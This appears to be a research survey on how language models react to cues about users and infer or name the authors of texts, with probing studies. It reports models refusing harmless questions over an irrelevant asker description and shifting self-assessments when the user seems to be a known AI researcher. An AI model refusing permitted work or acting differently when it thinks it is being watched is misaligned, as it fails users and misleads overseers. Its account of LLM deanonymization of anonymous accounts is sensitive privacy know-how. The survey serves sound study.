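*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared how typing errors affect base models and versions trained to follow instructions. On school maths problems, the instruction-trained Gemma models fell from about 48 to 33 points when 40% of the text had typing errors. In many cases the base versions lost as much or less. Sensitivity to typing errors therefore does not begin with assistant training. But heavy errors also make a problem harder to understand, so the results are weak evidence of how a model treats people who spell badly.

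### Irrelevant facts about the asker

Adding an irrelevant self-description to a clearly written question avoids the problem of lost meaning. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (*Who's Asking?*, 2025) used descriptions such as "an aspiring shipbroker" and told the models to answer objectively. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two of their five question collections, one of general trivia and one of yes-no-maybe questions about medical research.

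| Model | Trivia, no description | Trivia, unrelated description | Medical, no description | Medical, unrelated description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.6 | 60.0 | 40.2 | 18.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.5 | 88.3 | 45.0 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.8 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 78.5 | 78.4 | 48.0 | 39.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.1 | 88.3 | 49.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 45.1 | 41.8 |

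Every model lost accuracy on the medical questions, but only Claude 3 Sonnet, the oldest of the Claude models, did much worse on trivia. None of the six models changed significantly in accuracy on a set of very hard science questions.

Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases in which the description changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them the model claimed not to know something, and in 206 it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the asker. When a self-described safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to help with safecracking. These failures look more like misguided attempts to adapt to a reader than imitations of poor writing. In 35 cases, however, the model took on the asker's identity. For example, an orthodontist asked about a river, and the model replied that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry. Claude's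 "Well shucks" may reflect a similar confusion.

The asker's apparent reading level had a less consistent effect. On the hard science questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 48.5% of the time for people who seemed to read at a basic level and 53.8% for advanced readers. On trivia, its accuracy for the two groups differed by only 0.1 points. On a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell from 31.5% to 16.0% for sceptical askers and 14.5% for credulous ones. Because accuracy fell for both, the drop for credulous people does not show that the model exploits their credulity.

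### Recommendations and advice

Recommendations have no single right answer, and a user who mentions their race may want it taken into account. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 requests to seven chatbots, asking them to recommend universities or neighbourhoods in the United States. Some users stated their race, some mentioned things associated with a racial group, and some wrote in a dialect. The researchers used government statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

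Stated race had a strong effect, associated interests had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little. This contrasts with dialect's large effect on judgements about speakers. The requests varied mainly in grammar, so fuller versions of the dialects might have had more effect.

The researchers also asked each chatbot whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. The chatbots nearly always answered yes after Black users stated their race, but at most 7.7% of the time after indirect cues. The neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users were 36.5% Black on average when it answered yes and 17.1% when it answered no. With no cue to race, the figure was 12.5%, so some of its "no" answers must have been wrong. As in Yan and colleagues' film experiment, cues that the user was white made little difference.

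In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real people's conversations from PRISM as the cue. They placed each one before the same questions about health, law, benefits, politics and salaries, and compared the answers for different groups. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B gave significantly different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions in some of these areas. Both models were less likely to advise older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms.

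Many of these differences were small. The largest average gap in recommended salary was just over $400. Kearney and colleagues chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the shares would probably be lower for ordinary questions. The paper's title attributes the changes to "the way you talk", but PRISM's participants also chose different topics, and some may have stated their identity.

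### Recognised individuals

Models can also respond to who a particular person is. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model a logged-in user's email address. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong and colleagues used this to present Claude with 280 identities, 70 in each of four groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. A memory file also gave the user's name and occupation or employer. The study therefore tests how Claude uses an identity it is given, not whether it can infer one from prose.

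Claude did four tasks that did not depend on who the user was. It chose an action in an ethical dilemma and stated its confidence that it would really act that way, estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question, graded answers, and responded to possibly harmful requests. When the user seemed to be a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude's confidence that it would act as it said fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points, and its grades by 0.11 out of 10. Invented users with the same employers as these figures had a similar but smaller effect, so the employer explains only part of it. The average refusal rate did not change.

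Some individuals had much larger effects. When the user seemed to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5.0 points, almost eight standard deviations from the average for ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests with suspicion, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious of those from the linguist Emily Bender.

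Zhong and colleagues then compared Askell with four invented people in 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower for her than for ordinary users in 22 models, significantly in 16. The team had picked her because of her large effect on Claude, so this comparison could miss people who have a larger effect on other models. When they tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest effect and Askell ranked 45th.

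The models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main experiment with Claude, the reasoning mentioned it in 118 of 14,066 trials, or 0.84%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, mentioning it in 63% of its reasoning. Anthropic provides only summaries of some models' reasoning, which may leave out a passing mention. But with reasoning turned off, the names of well-known AI figures still lowered Claude's confidence by about 80% as much. Stating that an unknown user tested AI systems for misalignment lowered confidence by 3.8 points with reasoning and 1.7 without, so the effect of a stated job seems to depend more on explicit reasoning than the effect of a recognised name does.

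Poor writing cannot explain these shifts, because the questions were identical, but a broader form of imitation might. Documents that mention Askell probably often discuss how AI models should behave and the extent of their self-knowledge, so cautious statements about a model's own behaviour may be more probable after her name. Adapting to an expert reader would produce much the same caution.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

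Studies could separate the effect of how a question is written from the effect of who will read the answer by making the writer and the reader different people. Suppose Hale's grandson types an error-filled question about fever and says the answer is for Dr Osei. In other versions he writes carefully, or says the answer is for a classmate. If the answer's accuracy depends on his spelling whoever the reader is, imitation is the better explanation. If it depends on whether the answer is for the doctor or the classmate, the model is adapting to its reader. The questions should be equally easy for people to understand in both spellings.

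To find out when a difference arises, researchers could give the same questions and biographies to a base model and to versions saved at each later stage of its training as an assistant. A difference already present in the base model cannot come from human ratings. If it appears only after training on ratings, that would support Perez and colleagues' explanation, but would not show that the raters' misconceptions caused it. To test that, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on ratings from experts and one on ratings from people who know little about the subject, and compare how each answers users who seem uneducated.

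## Asking models to describe or name a writer

Researchers can also ask a model to describe a text's writer, for example by age and country, or to name them. If the answers are right more often than chance, the model has used something in the text. Wrong answers and refusals are harder to interpret, because the experiments with probes and decoders found that models often fail to report attributes that their activations contain.

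### Describing the writer

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues asked language models about the people behind 520 real Reddit profiles. According to *SPARC* (2026), which reviews this work, the test covered eight attributes, and models inferred personal information without having memorised the text. Larger models did better. The labels came from people who had investigated the profiles, so a high score means that a model agrees with careful human readers, who may also be wrong. The profiles are sensitive, so Staab and colleagues did not release them. Fu and colleagues used SynthPAI, a public substitute with invented authors.

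The 2024 forum post *Language Models Model Us* compared a model's answers with what people had said about themselves. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 essays from the dating site OKCupid, about 300 words per person, and asked questions such as whether the writer was male or female. The baseline in the table uses only how common each answer is.

| Attribute | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
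| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (up to 30 or over) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

Always answering "straight" would have done better than GPT-3.5 on sexuality. On age, GPT-3.5 was right more often than the baseline, but its probabilities were slightly worse by the Brier score. This score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better. With two options, a 50–50 answer scores 0.5 and a certain but wrong answer scores 2. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.53 and the baseline 0.50, so the model must often have given high probabilities to wrong answers.

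People describe themselves in dating profiles, so these essays contain many facts about their writers. One writer mentions being an engineer at a medical devices company, which makes a degree likely regardless of writing style. Excluding profiles with words that reveal gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%, but the researchers made no similar check for education or ethnicity. They also tried student essays on set topics, and accuracy on gender was still 80%. Choice of topic cannot explain that result, though the students may have used examples from their own lives.

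*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) removed people's explicit statements about themselves from their chatbot conversations, then compared Llama-3.3-70B with XGBoost, a conventional classifier. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Attribute | Most common answer | XGBoost | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
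| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The language model was far ahead on country but barely ahead on age. It also needed a median of 70% of a person's messages to identify age, compared with 5% for gender. On average, it needed 21% of the messages to identify men and 37% to identify women. A model that defaults to classifying a user as male until something suggests otherwise would produce the same difference, and the gender probe on Llama-3.2-3B seemed to have such a default.

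The paper attributes the model's success partly to stereotypes and partly to direct markers that remained in the text. Deleting "I live in Brazil", for example, may leave the name of a Brazilian bank. In an example from *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), someone complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, mentions the sunset prayer and the price of karak tea, and remembers watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A reader can conclude that the writer lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old. The writer's style contributes almost nothing to this conclusion, so a French translation would reveal just as much.

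A model that has to rely on style can badly misjudge the writer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on three texts whose writers' recorded ages did not fit the usual link between formality and age. The models misjudged the ages, their stated confidence was not a reliable sign of whether they were right, and they did not correct the mistake when they explained their answers. Three texts are enough to show that this error happens, but too few to show how often.

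### Candidate lists and open naming

How hard it is to identify a writer depends on the question. With a *closed set*, the model chooses from a list of candidates, so a random guess among ten is right 10% of the time. In *verification*, it decides whether two texts have the same author, and a random guess is right half the time if both answers are equally common. Miralles-González and colleagues used both kinds in their likelihood tests. *Open naming* provides no list, so a random name would almost never be right.

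But models do not pick names at random. If a model attributed every essay on American politics to the same columnist, it would be right whenever that columnist tested it with their own political essays. A convincing test of open naming therefore needs texts by many people, or at least a count of how often the model gives the same name to other people's writing.

Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, tested closed sets of bloggers from 2004. When three small open models received only a text and a list of author labels, they did about as well as chance. They were right 6% to 12% of the time with ten authors and 3% to 8% with 15. They could hardly have done better, because the labels were anonymous identifiers and nothing in the prompt connected them to anyone's writing. The result therefore doesn't show whether models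 recognise writers they encountered in training.

Habib and colleagues then added information about ten candidates, based on one writing sample from each. The table gives the best result for each method.

| Information about the candidates | Correct |
|---|---|
| The writing sample | 43.3% |
| A model's description of the sample's style | 33.3% |
| Style scores, using all 768 features | 36.6% |
| Style scores, narrowed to two candidates and selected features | 56.6% |

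The style scores come from LISA, a model that rates a text on features such as simple language or a negative tone. A program then picks the candidate with the most similar ratings, so the matching doesn't require a language model. All the methods beat the 10% expected by chance, but their ranking is uncertain because, with three texts per author, the gap between samples and descriptions is three texts out of 30. Habib and colleagues reached 56.6% after trying several settings. They do not mention choosing the settings on separate texts, so that figure is probably too high.

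Results also varied by model. On the ten authors for whom Qwen2.5-7B reached 43.3% with writing samples, neither of the other two models exceeded 16.6%. Habib and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang, Chen and Shu in which GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 84% with samples and advice on which features to compare, while GPT-3.5 reached 31%.

### Unpublished drafts by prolific writers

Open naming attracted wide attention in April 2026. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, the journalist Kelsey Piper described giving Claude Opus 4.7, then a new model, 125 words from an unpublished column about a television series. The model named her as the most likely author. She then tried other kinds of unpublished writing and other chatbots.

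| Text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel (about 500 words) | Piper | K. J. Parker | – |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | – |

A chatbot may have access to its user's name, so Piper turned off its memory and used a private mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper through Anthropic's developer interface. These checks were worthwhile because account settings can affect the guesses. One reader of The Argument who tried to repeat the test kept getting Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that most of the guesses came from a list of writers in their account settings. After they deleted the list, the model repeatedly named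 Piper.

Account information therefore seems an unlikely explanation, but several of the texts contained clues besides style. Piper writes political columns and has written about education, and the application essay describes competitive debating, which she had mentioned in public. The film review and the novel are better evidence that her style was recognizable, because she had published nothing in either genre. However, the opinions in the review could also have helped identify her.

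Piper also tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and the model failed to identify them. For one friend's chat messages, it guessed Piper and another member of the same channel. Piper suggests that friends pick up each other's habits. Another reader proposed that Claude names her because she is known for asking models to guess authors. Her instructions for the film review did describe the passage as part of a series of such tests, which might have pointed to her. To help settle this, someone could give the model the same instructions with essays by many other people and count how often it answers "Kelsey Piper".

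Other writers reported similar successes. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, and fewer from a eulogy with some biographical details removed. In *Claude knows who you are*, Patrick Stevens, who calls himself a very minor internet personality, reports that Opus 4.7 reliably named him from a new description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly mentioned online. His prompt told the model that it had identified him before, but that introduction alone did not produce his name. In the LessWrong thread *claude knows who you are*, another user reported success with a recent comment.

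Another prolific blogger found that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini all named them from three short texts, but none did so from four application essays written in 2003. Later in 2026, Stevens tried the newer Claude Opus 4.8, which refused much more often and never named him correctly when it did guess. Opus 4.8 named one better-known writer from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but it guessed who wrote another of that writer's essays only after four rounds of persuasion, and its first 20 guesses were wrong. Users wondered whether Anthropic had trained the model to decline or whether it was weaker at some tasks, but a handful of private trials can't settle this.

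Nearly all these reports come from people who write a great deal online and were curious enough to test models on their own writing, and those with striking results had more reason to publish them. These cases show that a model can sometimes name the writer of a new text, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### A test on 18,677 texts

In a much larger test from December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text*) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web search, writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers worked mainly through developer interfaces because, in an early run, Anthropic's programming tool had quoted the account holder's email address while attributing one of that person's own texts.

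The largest collection contained 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public. Six researchers contributed a second private collection of their own reviews. The remaining texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often four models named the right person. For papers, naming any author counted as correct, and for Reddit the model had to give the exact username.

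| Texts | Claude Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML reviews (15,136) | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Six researchers' reviews (398) | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Papers on language processing (120) | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories (206) | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |

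The models could not have achieved these results by always guessing one famous name, because the reviews had thousands of writers. They also could not have memorised who wrote the private reviews. A detector classified about half of the journal reviews as written by AI, and including those reviews lowered the scores. On the remaining journal reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 39.3% of the time.

The models seem to need earlier writing by the same person to identify a writer. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 contributions to the same forum over a year, but 2% of comments by users with none. It named every author whose books had at least 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, but identified who wrote only 4% of the stories by authors without a profile there. Desai and colleagues also showed models a name or username on its own and asked them to rate how familiar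 it was from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people whose names it rated 3, and none of those by people whose names it rated 0.

More reasoning helped most with people who were only somewhat familiar to the model. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. For very familiar accounts, it was about 90% at every setting.

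Models may also be able to use what they have stored about a person to imitate their writing. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, asked it for two comments in that user's style, and then asked the same model who had written them. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the users it had rated familiar and had identified from real comments, and for none of the unfamiliar users it had not identified. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, a human reader might not find them convincing.

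### Style, topic and disclosed facts

A correct name may come from clues other than the writer's style, such as researchers' tendency to cite their own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and in 17% of the others. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so this clue explains a minority of the successes.

A model can sometimes also name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the subject. For 34 papers that a detector judged to be human writing, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. With the two shorter inputs, the model was asked who works on the problem rather than who wrote the paper. The full text may help partly by revealing style, but it also adds details of the method and citations of the authors' earlier work.

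For journal reviews, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 28.4% of the time from the review itself, but only 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review. A review reveals the reviewer's expertise and opinions as well as their style, so all three could have contributed to the difference. In one signed review, the writer mentioned being mainly a wellbeing researcher and made a specialist point about economic growth. Fable 5.2 named the right person and cited both details, along with the British spelling.

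Paraphrasing is a more direct way to separate style from content. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice so that the style was harder to identify but the meaning stayed the same. The table shows the effect on Opus 5.5.

| Texts | Original | Paraphrased | Share of accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six researchers' reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
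| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Content seems to be enough for most of the papers that Opus 5.5 could identify, but wording matters much more in the six researchers' reviews. The small loss for stories is surprising, since readers tend to think style counts most in fiction. Famous authors may also have recognisable subjects and plots.

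These percentages measure the role of style only roughly, because a paraphrase may keep some of the writer's habits or drop a revealing detail. Paraphrasing also makes a text sound like AI, and the models rarely named the writer correctly when a detector classified the text as AI writing. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the new style misleading the model.

### Linking anonymous accounts

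A language model can help unmask an anonymous account even if it has no prior information about the writer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, the research programme MATS and Anthropic, used language models to match accounts that belong to the same person.

They report *recall* at a given *precision*. Recall is the share of people with a match whom the method links correctly, and precision is the share of proposed links that are correct. In one test, they removed names and other direct identifiers from about 89,000 accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, then searched those accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. At 99% precision, recall was 45.1%, compared with 0.1% for an older method based on a fixed list of attributes, such as cities and job roles.

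This success depends mostly on facts. Lermen and colleagues say their method relies mainly on the content of posts, whereas studies of authorship control for shared topics. A LinkedIn profile is a list of jobs and schools, so it has little style to compare with a forum post. In another test, they split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and compared only the films and opinions in each. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% when the two accounts shared one film and 48.1% when they shared ten or more. Lermen and colleagues did not measure how much style would add.

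The people in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their accounts, so they were probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. Every one of them also had a match to find. In practice, many people would have none, which lowers precision:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a match. Of those people, the method links a share R correctly and a share W to the wrong person. Of the people without a match, it links a share F to someone anyway. If R is 50% and W and F are both 3%, precision is 94% when everyone has a match, 62.5% when one person in ten does, and 14% when one in a hundred does.

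An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident links. Lermen and colleagues estimate that recall would still be about 9% at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By the formula, F must then be about one in a million or lower. They tested 5,000 people without a match, so their estimate must be based on finding no false links in that group. A sample of 5,000 is too small to establish so low a rate.

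In open naming, when Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time on the texts published online. That figure would probably be lower in a collection where fewer writers were familiar to the model.

### Explanations and refusals

Models usually give reasons for the names they choose, but those reasons may have little to do with how they reached the answer. Piper called many of Claude's explanations nonsense. For example, Claude justified naming her as the author of the film review by arguing that effective altruists famously love the film.

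When Desai and colleagues asked models for observations before the name, the explanations were more accurate. Gemini 4 Argon searched the web to check factual claims in four models' explanations of ICML reviews, including some of its own claims. It found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. However, the explanations averaged fewer than one checkable claim for every two texts, and even a true claim may not have influenced the model's answer.

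A better test is to change the evidence that a model cites. Desai and colleagues did this for a related question, whether a human or an AI wrote a text. In 9.5% of its explanations of human texts, Opus 5.5 argued that a date showed the text predated language models. But replacing every year with 2026 changed its verdicts about as rarely as running the same prompt twice. Nobody seems to have run the same test on models asked to name a writer.

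Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 the same question about 500 Reddit comments through two pieces of software. Through one, it refused 199 times and named the right user 145 times. Through the other, it refused 16 times and named the right user 181 times. The most common reason it gave for refusing was that a wrong guess could harm someone. Since the model was the same, the difference reflects its tendency to refuse more than its ability. Opus 4.8 may have had a similar tendency, but that would not explain its wrong guesses about Stevens.

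### What a base model could add

Researchers can test whether a base model recognizes a writer without having to persuade it to answer, because it has not been trained to refuse. *Language Models Model Us* mentions an anecdote in which the base version of GPT-4 named the blogger Gwern with 92% confidence from a 300-word comment. Gwern is extremely prolific, and a single comment cannot show how well the model would identify other people.

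A systematic test could place a byline after a new text and measure the probability of the writer's name. Some names are likely after almost any essay, so researchers should subtract the result for a text by someone else on the same subject:

gain = ln p(name | writer's text) − ln p(name | other text)

If "Kelsey Piper" had a probability of 2% after her own draft and 0.01% after another journalist's essay on the same television series, the gain would be ln 200, or about 5.3. The gain would be near zero if her name were just as likely after any text, or after any text on that subject. The measure would also detect partial recognition, such as a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, where an assistant would answer "I don't know".

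The forum post *Truesight* proposes further controls for tests of this kind, such as masking names and places, shuffling sentences, paraphrasing, and testing published and unpublished writers separately. Researchers could run these controlled tests on both a base model and the assistant trained from it. If the base model gave the right name a high probability but the assistant declined to answer or guessed wrong, the later training would be the likely cause of the failure. If both failed, the model probably never learned to connect that person's writing with their name.

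## What decodable attributes do and do not show about an inferred author

A model that names the writer of an unpublished review has used something in the text, but the name doesn't show whether the model inferred a person along the way. Probes look inside the model, and it is tempting to take an accurate probe as evidence of a *latent author*: a single internal estimate of who produced the text. That conclusion needs four premises:

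1. A probe can read an attribute of the writer, such as age, from the activations.
2. The reading adds to what the words alone give away.
3. The model uses the information when it predicts text.
4. One estimate combines many cues and shapes many predictions.

A model could satisfy the first three with several unconnected estimates. Andreas claimed only that models form and use partial representations of an author, which does not require them to combine those estimates into one.

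### Whether the probe learned the task itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn a task that the language model does not represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk for parts of speech. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels, which it kept wherever it appeared, so "tablets" might always have label 12. They then trained probes to predict these labels from activations. The labels in this *control task* have nothing to do with language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. A probe's *selectivity* is the difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task.

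| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is no better on the real task but far better at memorising, so its high score is weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

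A similar control for writers would assign each person a random "age group" and use it for all their texts. Because the labels are random, no probe could beat chance on new writers, and one that did well on new texts by writers in its training set would be recognising those individuals or their usual subjects. The same risk arises with real labels when a public figure's posts appear in both the training and test sets.

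In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to penalising probes for memorising, since knowing individual words is part of knowing a language. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain.

### The same information in a different form

That amount has an upper limit, because activations cannot contain more information about the writer than the text does:

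I(attribute; activations) ≤ I(attribute; text)

Here I is *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all writers are British, whether a given writer is British is uncertain by 1 bit. A text that raises the probability to 0.8 leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and no layer of the model can justifiably reduce this further.

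Pimentel and colleagues show that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations contain as much information as the sentence, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. An encrypted copy of Hale's letter also contains as much information about Hale as the original, but nobody would call it an estimate of Hale's age. The dispute about latent authors is therefore about how the model organises and uses the information.

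If a simple formula can extract the attribute, that is one sign of organisation, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that "ease of extraction" is hard to define. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to measure it, which Lauscher and colleagues later used for age and gender.

Even easily extracted information may come from individual words. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. BERT provided more information than fastText about parts of speech in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was at most 12%. Garg's word counts matched the published probes on role-played users, which raises the same doubt about the second premise for writers.

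A probe that predicts an attribute better than word counts do is stronger evidence that the model represents the author, but it may still reflect general knowledge. The inequality assumes a reader who already knows how every kind of person writes. Someone who has never heard of karak tea could learn from a model's activations that a writer who mentions it probably lives near the Gulf, because the model's parameters store that association. The activations might represent a place associated with the tea without representing the writer.

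### Hidden states and the model's own output

Researchers also ask whether a model's activations (*hidden states*) contain information that does not appear in its output. Studies from 2026 mostly examined whether a model's answer was right, not who wrote a text. They are still relevant because a probe can often predict a writer's gender when the model gives no useful answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 logical arguments, half of them invalid. The model judged every argument valid, but a linear probe separated valid from invalid arguments with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference between the model's "YES" and "NO" scores separated them almost as well, at 0.887, although "YES" always scored higher. Moving the cutoff for that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter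 model, the probe's advantage over the output scores was only 0.008.

Other comparisons also found that probes add little:

- Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, tested 12 models on three collections of knowledge questions. In all 36 combinations, a direction in the activations identified the right answer less often than the best method based on the output.
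- Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models.
- *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that hidden states increased the AUROC of error detection by 0.0016 to 0.0596 over information from the output.

Decoding does sometimes beat the model's output. On TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues' direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 percentage points. A direction based on the answers without the questions achieved 96% of that accuracy, so much of the advantage may come from how true the answer sounds by itself. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities a query requires. The probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of queries, compared with 68.0% for the model's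 written classifications. But written answers can be wrong even when the output probabilities contain the right information, as happened with Villuri and colleagues' model.

OLMo usually gave the highest probability to the user's stated gender, even though it rarely named that gender and the probe often missed it. Anyone who claims that a model has hidden an inference about its user should therefore compare the probe with those probabilities as well as with the model's answers.

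Some properties may not be in the activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer was correct by at most about three percentage points over prompt features. The paper describes correctness as a relation between output and world "that the model need not represent", whereas the model has to compute whether it will refuse. A writer's true age is also a fact about the world. If the model has estimated that age, a probe could find the estimate, but the estimate may be wrong.

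What a probe detects depends on where it is applied. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a model encodes that a maths problem is solvable and whether its output states this, and concluded that the two have distinct representations. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to output, as TalkTuner's reading probes may have done.

### Removing what a probe can read

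*Amnesic probing* tests whether a model uses a property by making that property unreadable from the model's activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes for a grammatical property on BERT's activations and projected out the directions the probes used. They repeated this with new probes on what remained until no probe did better than always giving the most common answer. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

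Without any edit, word prediction was 94.0% to 94.1% accurate.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
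| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe can detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing a property affected word prediction. In the random control, removing 585 arbitrary directions also made word prediction much less accurate, so a drop in accuracy alone does not show that the model was using the removed property.

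The phrase result depends on the task, however. In that test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. A model may therefore use a property only when the prediction requires it. For example, a direction for nationality might matter for predicting "colour" but not "the".

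Removing one property may also remove others correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by supplying the correct label again and retraining the model's final step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so the loss of that property could account for nearly all of the damage. A similar test for writers would remove every direction that linearly separates British from American text, check whether "whilst" still makes "colour" more probable, and then check whether supplying the nationality restores the effect.

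Steering results are harder to interpret when steering fails. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only slightly above the 66.7% from always choosing the more common category. None of 29 steering setups reliably improved the model's accuracy, although steering changed 38% to 56% of answers in the runs Liu examined in full.

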